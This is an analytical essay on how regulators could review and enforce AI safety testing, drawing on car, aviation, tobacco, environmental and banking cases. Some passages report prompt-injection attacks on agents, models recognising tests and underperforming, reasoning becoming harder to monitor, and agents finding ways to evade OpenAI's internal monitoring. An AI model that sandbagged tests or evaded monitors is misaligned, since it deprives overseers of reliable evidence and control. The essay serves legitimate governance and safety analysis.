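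Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV would then have had to hold one within 21 days, but the suspension would have stayed in force in the meantime. (The maker of a discredited drug, by contrast, could keep selling it while it argued.) The suspension had no end date, and according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the company could return only when it had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction". It could still test cars with a safety driver on board, so it could collect the evidence it needed.

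The fines came later:

| Authority | What it did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Settled allegations that Cruise had covered up the incident | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Consent order over incomplete crash reports, with a corrective plan and quarterly meetings for at least two years | $1.5 million |
| U.S. Attorney's Office, November 2024 | Three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which Cruise admitted to providing a false record to influence an investigation | $500,000 |

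Cruise's penalties over a 2023 crash came to about $2.1 million: a state fine (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*), an NHTSA penalty (Insurance Journal, 2024) and a criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, so the fines alone would hardly have changed its plans.

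The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads within a day, almost a year before the federal penalties. Days later the company also halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country, which the DMV had no power to order. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Newsday reported. A year after the crash, Cruise had not said when the service would return, according to Motor Authority (2024). General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

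The DMV did not restore Cruise's permits on the basis of the software update alone. It wanted Cruise to show that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension, including its failure to tell officials what had happened. A regulator that could only order a repair would have had to accept the new software as sufficient.

### How Volkswagen came to admit cheating

Cars in the United States need no safety approval, but they do need an emissions certificate from the EPA. Manufacturers must get one for each group of vehicles every model year, before they sell any. They usually run the emissions test themselves, mostly on rollers in a laboratory.

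In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned the work. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. The researchers reported in May 2014 that one had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other up to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory.

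The EPA and California's Air Resources Board asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall of about 500,000 cars to update their software. California's engineers tested repaired cars the following spring and found that the update had helped only a little. They kept testing, and none of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for what they measured.

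By the summer of 2015 Volkswagen wanted certificates for its 2016 diesels. The agencies made clear that they would not issue them until the company could explain the old results and show that the new cars would not have the same problem. According to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted only then, on 3 September, that its software switched the full pollution controls on when it detected a laboratory test and turned them down on the road. The software detected tests using clues such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running.

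The threat probably wasn't the only cause. Two weeks earlier, a Volkswagen employee had told California officials about the software against his supervisors' instructions, as the company acknowledged when it later pleaded guilty to federal crimes. But the company had held out for 15 months against published evidence, direct questions and failed retests. That summer, it became unable to sell the next year's cars without giving an answer.

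The agencies could also withhold certificates for a similar product without first proving fraud, because measurements that nobody could explain were reason enough. To fine Volkswagen for cheating, they would have needed to work out how the software did it.

### Boeing's share of the FAA's work

Boeing's 737 MAX went through a full approval process before it carried passengers, but the process failed. The FAA has long authorised manufacturers' employees to check their companies' designs on the agency's behalf. It has fewer engineers than Boeing, and they know the aircraft less well, and it delegated most of the work on the MAX to the company.

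The plane's MCAS software could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. The FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

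Boeing also had an alarming test result. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the outcome catastrophic. Congressional investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, although some Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency knew about the result.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the flight-control software MCAS on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed, this one flown by Ethiopian Airlines, killing 157 people.

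China grounded the plane the next day and European regulators the day after. The FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. It grounded the plane by emergency order on 13 March, after new satellite data and evidence from the crash site showed similarities between the two flights. The agency had the power to ground the plane all along, but it waited for evidence that the crashes had a common cause, while regulators elsewhere acted on suspicion.

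### Getting the plane back into the air

The grounding lasted 20 months. Before a MAX could fly passengers again in the United States, the FAA required new software that compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. Airlines had to separate some of the wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had worked hard to avoid when selling the plane. The FAA also took back the job of issuing the certificate for each new MAX, which it had delegated to Boeing's employees.

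Congress changed the delegation system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a command from the pilot. The agency approves each manufacturer's employee who works on its behalf. It must also examine the assumptions about human behaviour behind a new kind of critical system before it delegates the rest of the checking. Supervisors who improperly pressure those employees can face penalties.

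Congress did not end delegation, presumably because the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to do the work itself. But the agency has since used its remaining powers more readily. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar planes within a day and soon barred Boeing from increasing MAX production until it improved its quality control. As with Volkswagen, the regulator could restrict future sales without waiting for a fine or a trial.

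### What would work on a hosted model?

A hosted model, one that runs only on servers the developer controls, is easier to recall than a car. On average, companies had repaired only 73.4% of the vehicles they recalled in 2024, by NHTSA's count, partly because owners don't have to bring them in. Over-the-air software updates for cars are the closest equivalent to fixing a hosted model, and they at least partly remedied recalls of 4.4 million vehicles in 2025. The developer of a hosted model can go further by changing it for every user at once or turning it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

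American and British reviewers have no permit to suspend. If a developer needed a licence to offer a frontier model, a regulator could stop the service, say what was wrong and leave the company to show that it had fixed the problem, as California's DMV did with Cruise. The regulator could let the company keep testing the model in a secure setting, much as Cruise could still test its cars with safety drivers. Suspending a model would hurt more people than suspending Cruise's service did, though, because businesses build their own products on these models. That is a good reason to give the developer a prompt hearing, as California did, and to restrict only the dangerous ability where possible.

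The power to refuse approval for the next product might work even better in AI than it did with diesel cars, because frontier developers release models every few months, while Volkswagen needed new certificates once a year. Suppose the invented developer's model is already on sale when government testers get biological help from it that the company failed to get in 300 attempts. A regulator that had to approve the next model could withhold approval until the developer explained the difference. China's filing system gives officials this kind of power over a company that wants to launch a new service. The EU has only its interim measures for emergencies.

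Such a power is easy to abuse, because an official could delay a new model to punish a company for its politics or to win a concession unrelated to safety. The Volkswagen case suggests that the regulator should ask only about problems the next product could share, and should have to say what would resolve them. The agencies in that case had something to ask about only because somebody had tested the cars independently.

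AI law already relies on something like Boeing's arrangement, since developers do most of the testing and Illinois will have them pay their own auditors. The MAX case suggests that a reviewer who accepts a company's own testing must be able to reopen it, see the raw results and repeat the tests when the product changes. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after the system's first safety assessment. An AI developer might likewise test one version of a model, then give it new tools or loosen its filters before release.

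### Why nobody can recall released weights

All of this becomes much harder once a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can withdraw the licence, delete the original and publish a safer version, but people who already have copies can keep running them on their own computers.

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies continued to circulate.

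Released model weights resemble the DTN inflators, which NHTSA could ban but could not find. A regulator could similarly order websites to stop distributing a model and cloud companies to stop running it. That would deter casual users and keep the model out of most commercial products. But the number of inflators will fall as cars are scrapped, whereas anyone with a surviving copy of a model can make any number of others.

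Car owners also have more reason to cooperate with a recall than people who misuse AI models. Car companies fail to reach about a quarter of the vehicles they recall, even though most people whose air bag might kill them want a new one. Someone who downloaded a model to make a pathogen wants to keep the dangerous version, and he might learn from a recall notice which version to look for.

Suspending the developer's permit or reopening its tests would do nothing about those copies. If the company planned to release another model and the regulator had authority over it, withholding approval could still make the company explain what went wrong, which might prevent a second mistake. Suppose the hypothetical developer published its weights after 300 weak test attempts, and skilled testers got usable biological help from the model a month later. The regulator could be sure of keeping the model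 from misusers only before the first download, so officials would now have to look for protection elsewhere, for instance by asking companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers more carefully.

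## How can a reviewer show that AI test results are inadequate?

American car regulators could show that the DTN air bag inflators were dangerous because twelve of them had burst in crashes. A reviewer of a frontier model usually has only test results, and she has to say what is wrong with them before anybody gets hurt. To order new tests, impose a fine or block a release, she needs a standard clear enough that the company can work out in advance how to meet it and a judge can check whether it did.

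### What the laws ask for

Legislators have worded such standards very differently. The last column applies each standard to the invented developer, as if the law covered its model.

| Law | Wording | Evidence needed about the 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law | "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" | The reviewer names a practical method the developer skipped, such as using trained biologists |
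| US tobacco law | "appropriate for the protection of the public health" | The developer shows that the benefits to the whole population outweigh the risks |
| EU AI Act, duty to test | methods "reflecting the state of the art" | Officials show how good testers work today and where the developer fell short |
| EU AI Act, power to demand a safeguard | "serious and substantiated concern" | Officials produce worrying results from their own evaluation |
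| California's SB 53 | no "materially false or misleading" statement | The attorney general compares what the developer published with its records |
| US export rule used against Fable 5 | "unacceptable risk" | Officials explain their fears; the rule names no test |

The wording from drug law deals best with weak testing, because a reviewer can show that the tests were inadequate by pointing to one obvious omission. A "state of the art" standard lets officials keep up with better methods without a new law, but a developer may struggle to know what the standard required when it ran its tests. A numerical standard, such as China's rule that a model must refuse 95% of certain questions, can be checked with simple arithmetic, but it doesn't help if the questions were too easy to refuse.

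### What 300 failures can prove

Suppose every attempt to get biological help has the same chance, p, of succeeding, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 1%, that chance would be about 5%. After 300 failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians approximate this upper bound as 3/n after n attempts without a success, which here gives 3/300, or 1%.

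The true success rate may be zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate of 1%. At that rate, a million attempts after release would produce about 10,000 successes, and one person would have an even chance of succeeding within about 70 tries. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the developer would need three million attempts without a success.

Even this calculation favors the developer, because the bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose one attempt in a thousand after release comes from a skilled attacker who succeeds a fifth of the time, as the red-teamers did when they got usable help in 60 of 300 attempts, and everyone else fails. A million attempts would then include 200 successes, all by the people best able to use the answers. The overall success rate would be 0.02%, so the developer's 1% bound would be correct but would not reveal the danger.

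The attempts may not be independent either. If 300 people typed nearly the same sentence, the developer came closer to running one test than 300. After release, attackers also learn from each other, so once somebody posts a wording that works, later attempts will succeed far more often.

A reviewer should therefore ask who made the attempts before asking how many there were. Thirty independent failures by skilled attackers would give a looser bound on the success rate, about 10%, but that bound would apply to the relevant attackers. For a harm that might kill thousands, neither bound is enough. The developer would need other evidence, such as evidence that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or that a separate filter catches dangerous answers.

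Showing that a model is dangerous takes far fewer attempts. A single usable answer disproves a claim that the model "cannot" help. The 60 successes imply that the red-teamers' true success rate is roughly 16% to 25%.

### How hard did the testers try?

In January 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured how much testers' effort affects test results. Its staff hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent read while doing office tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then designed new attacks for the same model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. Making 25 attempts with each attack instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A company that tested only the existing attacks could have truthfully reported 11%.

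Outside testers often lack the means to try that hard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often give them limited access, little information and little time. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper proposes three levels, from black-box access, in which testers can use the model but learn almost nothing else about it, to white-box access, in which they can examine its internals and receive comprehensive information. If reports stated the level of access and the time allowed, a reviewer could judge how much weight to give a clean result.

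Even when testers are skilled and have full access, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, as newer Claude models may have done in AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 incident. In a capability test, such a model could perform below its ability, and its biology score would then make it look safer than it is.

Testers have looked for such problems in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This reasoning can show, for example, that a model gave a harmless answer only because it recognized that it was being tested. Such evidence may be getting scarcer. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If a model can solve a hard problem without writing out the steps, a transcript that shows no problems is much weaker evidence that there are none.

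### Complete reports of weak tests

Developers usually publish their test results in a model card, a document describing a new model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked which categories of information 100 of these cards included. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, but safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. The leading developers may do better than average. The study found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety evaluations of the five recent models it compared, with biological risk assessments and red-teaming by several outside organisations.

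These figures measure whether a topic appears, not whether anybody tested it well. The invented developer's card would get credit for having a biology section with a number in it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for bringing together published evaluation records, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as proof of rigorous testing.

A more detailed reporting standard would make weak tests easier to spot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes one for chemical and biological tests, so that outsiders can judge what the results mean. It notes that on ordinary benchmarks, companies have sometimes tried several versions of a model to get a better score, or compared their model with rivals' outdated results. A form that required the developer to state who made the 300 attempts, and what they typed, would expose the problem in the invented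 case, though the developer would still have to run better tests.

### Few agreed limits

The reviewer also needs a standard to compare the results with. *Evaluation Cards* does not judge whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the jurisdiction and the use. Companies set their own danger thresholds, and governments have mostly not replaced them with public ones.

Critics of the Fable 5 order complained about this gap. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the commentator Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that the order was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless".

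The director of the National Security Agency sets Executive Order 14409's classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider has the authority to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, review the standard, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, so they could check the test without showing developers how to game it.

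### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer with uncertain evidence can block a safe model or pass a dangerous one. If she demands stronger evidence of safety, she will pass fewer dangerous models but block more safe ones.

How strict a reviewer should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and C the harm from blocking a safe one. Blocking the model does less expected harm than releasing it when p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + H). If a wrong release would do 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the reviewer should block the model whenever p exceeds 1%.

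The formula is hard to use because nobody has good estimates of H or C. Someone who expects the next model to speed up cancer research will count delay as a much greater loss than someone who mainly fears engineered pathogens would. H is also larger for a model with downloadable weights than for one the developer can switch off.

Laws seldom specify how likely it must be that a model is safe before it can be released, but the burden of proof has a similar effect. Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe blocks more safe models than requiring officials to prove that it is dangerous, but it also lets fewer dangerous ones through. If a case is still undecided at the deadline, the default rule determines whether the model can be released.

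The 300 weak attempts should change the reviewer's estimate of p very little, so under either rule the decision depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. Ordering a proper test would reduce both kinds of error but cause a short delay. A law could let her extend the deadline once, for a stated reason and a fixed number of weeks. She could then wait for better evidence before deciding, and the developer would know when the wait would end.

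### When a company says the rules changed

American judges usually ask whether an agency examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation for its decision, rather than redoing its science. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court called this review "narrow" and said that judges should not substitute their own opinion for the agency's.

That case was about e-cigarette liquids in dessert, candy and fruit flavours. The FDA must refuse a new tobacco product unless the company shows that selling it would be appropriate for the protection of public health. Officials weigh the smokers who might quit against the people, especially teenagers, who might start.

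Two companies applied to the FDA to sell sweet-flavoured e-cigarettes and submitted reviews of published research. One added a survey in which 83% of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them stop smoking. The FDA rejected both applications. Neither company had supplied a randomised trial, a study following the same users over time, or other robust evidence that its flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did.

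The companies complained that the FDA had changed the requirements after they applied. The FDA had told applicants in a slideshow that no specific studies were necessary, and had not explicitly described the comparison with tobacco flavours in any guidance. After the application deadline, it called the lack of a trial or long-term study a "fatal flaw" in an internal memorandum. The full federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed that the agency had misled the companies.

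The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. The justices asked whether the FDA had changed its position and, if so, whether the agency had acknowledged the change and given good reasons for it. They found no change in the evidence requirements. The FDA had never promised to accept weaker evidence, had warned that literature reviews carried less weight, and had told companies to tie any study to their own products. The agency's demand for a comparison with tobacco flavours followed naturally from its earlier guidance. The justices also accepted the agency's assurance that its reviewers had not relied on the memorandum.

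The FDA had a weaker case on the companies' plans for keeping their products away from teenagers. It had called such plans critical but then did not read them, "for the sake of efficiency". It did not ask the Supreme Court to overturn the finding that this was an error, but argued that reading the plans would have made no difference. The justices sent that question back to the lower court, and The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) pointed out that they gave little guidance on how to answer it.

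If Congress gave an AI reviewer similar powers, she could probably reject the 300 attempts without listing every required test in advance. She would need to have warned developers that the evidence must be rigorous, read this developer's evidence, and explained why amateurs' failures are weak evidence of what skilled attackers could do.

She would have less freedom if she treated every developer this way. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out another group of FDA refusals to authorise e-cigarettes in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration*. The judges held that the FDA had turned its demand for comparative evidence into a binding rule without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. They noted that the agency had refused more than 1.2 million flavoured products while approving only a handful. Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces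 APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, by the law firm that represented the companies, stresses that the court did not reject the standard or allow anyone to sell the products. The FDA may still adopt the standard through the proper procedure.

Agency rulemaking would be slow for an AI regulator, and Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that it may not keep pace with the technology. The regulator could put lasting requirements in a formal rule, such as a requirement that testers be as skilled as likely attackers, and describe current techniques in guidance that officials can revise. The guidance would have to allow other good evidence, or a court might treat it as another unwritten rule.

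### Is blocking a model censorship?

A developer could also argue that blocking its model violates the First Amendment. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, bases this argument on two rights. The first is the right to receive information, whatever its source. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The second is publishers' right to editorial control, which Barthold thinks covers a developer's choice of training data and safeguards.

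Barthold adds that the government cannot avoid the problem by regulating the company instead of its users, because restricting a bookseller also restricts what the public can read. He mainly objects to bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from chatbots. But an order blocking a whole model would restrict much more, since users would lose its help with history essays and tax forms as well as with biology.

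Some lawyers and scholars reply that a model's output is not speech. One argument, reported by Columbia Journalism Review, is that words count as speech only if the speaker knows what he is saying when he says it, and no speaker knows this when a model generates text. In 2025, early in a case about a chatbot, a federal judge said she was "not prepared" to call its output speech. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case settled without a final answer. Lyons believes the Constitution protects many outputs.

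Mark and Scher offer a stronger reply, because it holds even if the output is speech. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with AI, though probably not a model's weights, but they think a licensing law could still survive. The law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. If the law singled out particular content, such as instructions for making a pathogen, the government would also have to show that it had a compelling interest and that the restriction was narrowly drawn.

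Laws rarely pass that test, but some have on national security grounds. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Preventing biological attacks is at least as serious an aim. Officials would have more trouble defending a refusal based on a vague fear that a model might someday escape control.

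Milder rules could face challenges too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may also conflict with the First Amendment, and describes California as an early test. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the customer that sued over the Fable 5 order made a related argument that a model's answers fall under sanctions law's exemption for "informational materials", which reflects free-speech values.

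The requirement that the government justify a refusal conflicts with drug-style approval, in which the company has to prove its case. A law might satisfy both by requiring developers to submit tests that meet a published standard and requiring the reviewer to prove where those tests fall short. She could do that with the 300 attempts. But if skilled testers then found that a biology filter would remove the danger, she would struggle to defend an order that kept the entire model from the public.

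## Do stronger powers change what companies do?

A company may find it cheaper to pay a fine than to test properly, even if a reviewer can prove that its tests were weak and win in court. A simple rule from economics is that a penalty deters a company if the chance of getting caught (p) times the penalty (F) exceeds the gain from breaking the rule (G), or p × F > G.

Suppose the invented developer takes in $500 million a year. By settling for 300 amateur attempts, it gains $5 million from saving on testers' fees and releasing its model sooner. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the developer still profits even if officials always catch it. A $15 million fine would deter it if the chance of being caught were above one in three.

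### How large are the fines?

California's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. The state's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is therefore less than one day's revenue for any company that could owe it. The table shows how long a company takes to bring in revenue equal to each maximum fine.

| Maximum fine | Company with $500 million a year | Company with $50 billion a year |
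|---|---|---|
| South Korea, about $20,000 for ignoring a corrective order | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |
| California, $1 million per violation | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, $3 million for a repeated violation | 2 days | 32 minutes |
| EU, 3% of yearly turnover | 11 days | 11 days |

For the smaller company, the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million would be slightly higher. Only the EU's fine grows with the company.

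The American limits apply to each violation, so a company could owe several fines. A developer that hid 40 successful attempts in one report might have committed one violation or many, and no court has yet decided how to count them under these laws.

The calculations also leave out costs that the statutes don't set. Bad publicity can drive away customers, and an official finding can help people who want to sue. Cruise's fines were trivial for General Motors, but the loss of Cruise's permits took its driverless cars off California's roads. If the invented developer earned all its revenue from one model, a 30-day suspension would cost it about $41 million in sales, before any savings on computing. At that figure, even a one-in-eight chance of suspension would outweigh the $5 million gain.

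### What happened when regulators fined paper mills

Some of the best evidence on fines comes from water pollution. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines 217 large American pulp and paper mills, using records from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit with numerical limits on two common pollutants and reported its discharges every month. Twenty-three state and federal authorities supervised the mills, but only eight fined any mill for exceeding these limits.

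In the year after an authority fined one mill, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% on average across all the mills in the state, and in the second year the reduction was about 27%. Other mills in the state improved almost as much as the fined mill. Violations were already uncommon, at just over 2% of mills in an average month, so a 64% fall would bring the rate below 1%.

The size of a fine seems to have mattered less than whether anyone was fined. A 1% larger fine reduced the probability of a violation by only 0.11%. If that relationship held for bigger changes, doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did.

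The economists adjusted for differences between mills and for inspectors' habit of visiting the ones they suspected. But authorities did not choose at random when to fine. An authority that had just decided to enforce the rules more strictly might also have frightened mills in ways the data did not capture, and the economists would then have attributed that effect to the fine. The mills also measured their own pollution, so some might have responded to a fine by lying. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills that inspectors were visiting reported more violations than others, and found no significant difference, even after fines. The risk of prison for falsifying reports probably discouraged employees from lying.

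Later research mostly supports the main result. Gray and Shimshack's 2011 literature review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, found that enforcement consistently reduced violations, both at the companies it targeted and at others, and also reduced pollution. Another paper by Shimshack and Ward found that enforcement led plants to cut discharges further below their legal limits, which makes sense if operators cannot control discharges exactly and want a margin for error.

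Fear of punishment does not fully explain compliance, though. Few of the violations in the paper-mill data led to a sanction, yet most mills complied most of the time. James Alm and Shimshack, in *Environmental enforcement and compliance*, conclude that deterrence is important but limited, and that regulators also need other tools.

Fines can also be a small part of what enforcement costs a company. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* reports that in fiscal year 2011, EPA enforcement made companies invest about $19 billion in pollution controls, more than a hundred times the $168 million they paid in fines. A company that would barely notice a $1 million fine may take an order to rebuild its safeguards much more seriously.

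### Would AI developers react like paper mills?

There are only a few frontier developers, and they watch each other closely. If a regulator fined one for weak testing, its competitors' lawyers would probably read the decision the same day. The evidence from the mills may therefore understate the effect of a first fine on an AI developer.

But a mill could look up its limit and measure its discharge every month, while a developer can argue for years about whether its tests were good enough. The effect of a fine on the mills had more than halved by the second year, by which time a frontier developer may have released several models. The gain from breaking the rule may also be far larger in AI, where a few weeks' lead can win big customers. And a small regulator that puts most of its staff on one case has fewer people to watch the other developers, who will notice.

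Because developers test their own models, larger fines also give them a reason to hide bad results. Shimshack and Ward cite the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who showed that a regulator can reward companies for reporting their own violations without making violations more attractive. Suppose the fine is $15 million and the chance of getting caught is one in three. A company that keeps quiet loses $5 million on average. If the regulator charges slightly less than $5 million to any company that confesses, confessing is cheaper than keeping quiet, and breaking the rule still costs about as much as before.

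This discount works only if the company knows it has something to report. The hypothetical developer does not know whether its model can help make a pathogen, because it did not test thoroughly enough. A law would also need to penalise companies for failing to test thoroughly, or they would have an incentive to remain ignorant of the risks.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators can use both persuasion and punishment. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Officials start at the wide base by trying to persuade the company, and most cases should end there. If the company won't cooperate, officials move up to warnings, fines and prosecution, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. They move back down if it starts to cooperate.

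In this theory, the mild steps work because the company knows severe ones are available. Starting gently also helps because a well-meaning company may stop volunteering information if it is fined without first getting a phone call.

American car recalls fit the theory well, because manufacturers usually agree to them knowing that NHTSA could order one. A 2008 law gave many British regulators graded sanctions of the kind the theory recommends, but AISI can only try to persuade companies.

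The evidence from paper mills is harder to interpret. At least ten authorities issued formal notices or orders over the two pollutants but never a fine, so the small average effect of mild sanctions is unsurprising. But Shimshack and Ward did not test the pyramid's central claim, that notices work better where fines back them up. Their results support having fines, but give weaker support for starting with milder sanctions.

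The theory also depends on the company believing that officials would use the top step. If a regulator's only severe power is to switch off a model that hospitals and government agencies rely on, it may never dare to use it, and the developer can guess that. Moving up the pyramid also takes time. A developer could spend three months answering letters about a model and then replace it. For frontier models, the most useful steps may be in the middle, where a sanction can hurt the company without cutting off its customers.

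### When regulators rejected five banks' plans

American bank regulators have a middle step of this kind. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required large banks to write "living wills", plans for how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. Like an AI safety report, a living will is a company's own account of how it would handle a disaster that has not happened. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can jointly reject a plan as "not credible" without showing that the bank is in trouble.

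On 13 April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected the resolution plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). The two regulators had never jointly rejected a bank's plan before. According to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News, the faults included how banks would hold cash and move it between subsidiaries, and how executives would report problems during a crisis.

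Each bank received a letter listing the deficiencies in its plan and had until 1 October to fix them. If it failed, the regulators could restrict its growth and activities or make it hold more capital. If it still had not fixed the plan two years after that, they could make it sell parts of its business. In its letter to Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve (2016) also required the bank to explain in a public section what it had done about each problem.

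The law required the two regulators to agree. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank faced the October deadline.

Four of the five banks fixed their plans in time. Wells Fargo fixed one of its three deficiencies but not the two concerning its legal structure and shared services. In December the regulators barred it from setting up international bank entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary, as the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016) reported. They also warned that they would stop some of its existing businesses from growing if its next attempt failed.

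Wells Fargo submitted a better plan in March 2017. The regulators accepted it and lifted the restrictions on 24 April, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017). All five banks had satisfied the regulators in just over a year, and only one was sanctioned.

The threat of sanctions probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because big banks deal with these regulators all the time and have many reasons to please them. Comparing them with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which regulators criticized without setting the October deadline, doesn't help much, because those two also had to submit new plans in 2017 and could have failed then.

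A plan that satisfies regulators may also not work in a real bankruptcy. In *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*, Cetorelli and Traina examined whether investors took living wills seriously. They compared banks subject to the rules with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other firms used to estimate what would have happened without the rules. They estimated that living wills raised a bank's yearly cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, or about 10% of its total funding costs. The effect was stronger for banks that had posed more risk to the financial system beforehand.

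Cetorelli (2018) takes this as evidence that investors had become less confident of a government bailout. If so, the plans had an effect beyond paperwork. But the estimate covers the rules as a whole, not the 2016 rejections specifically, and regulators introduced many other rules for big banks in the same years.

An AI reviewer with similar powers could reject the report on the 300 attempts, explain that the tests needed skilled attackers, and set a deadline for new ones. If the developer missed it, the reviewer could bar the developer from releasing new models or signing up large customers until it had done the tests. Existing users would keep their access. These powers would suit weak tests better than alarming results, because a limit on growth leaves a dangerous model running. The deadlines would also have to be much shorter than those for banks, or the developer would have moved on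 to another model.

### What AI developers have changed so far

Neither California nor the European Commission has announced a fine for poor safety testing, so most of the evidence about AI companies concerns outside criticism with no legal force. In 2026 OpenAI let METR test the system that monitors AI agents working inside the company. METR reported in October that it had found several ways for agents to avoid monitoring. It also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes.

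A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with several layers of automated checks, backed by human responders. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) for its most capable models. It was not monitoring such runs when METR's test began.

METR almost certainly deserves credit for the patches, since it found the flaws. The wider changes may have had other causes. OpenAI had announced stronger monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August, two months before METR published. It cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its forthcoming Astra model might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking.

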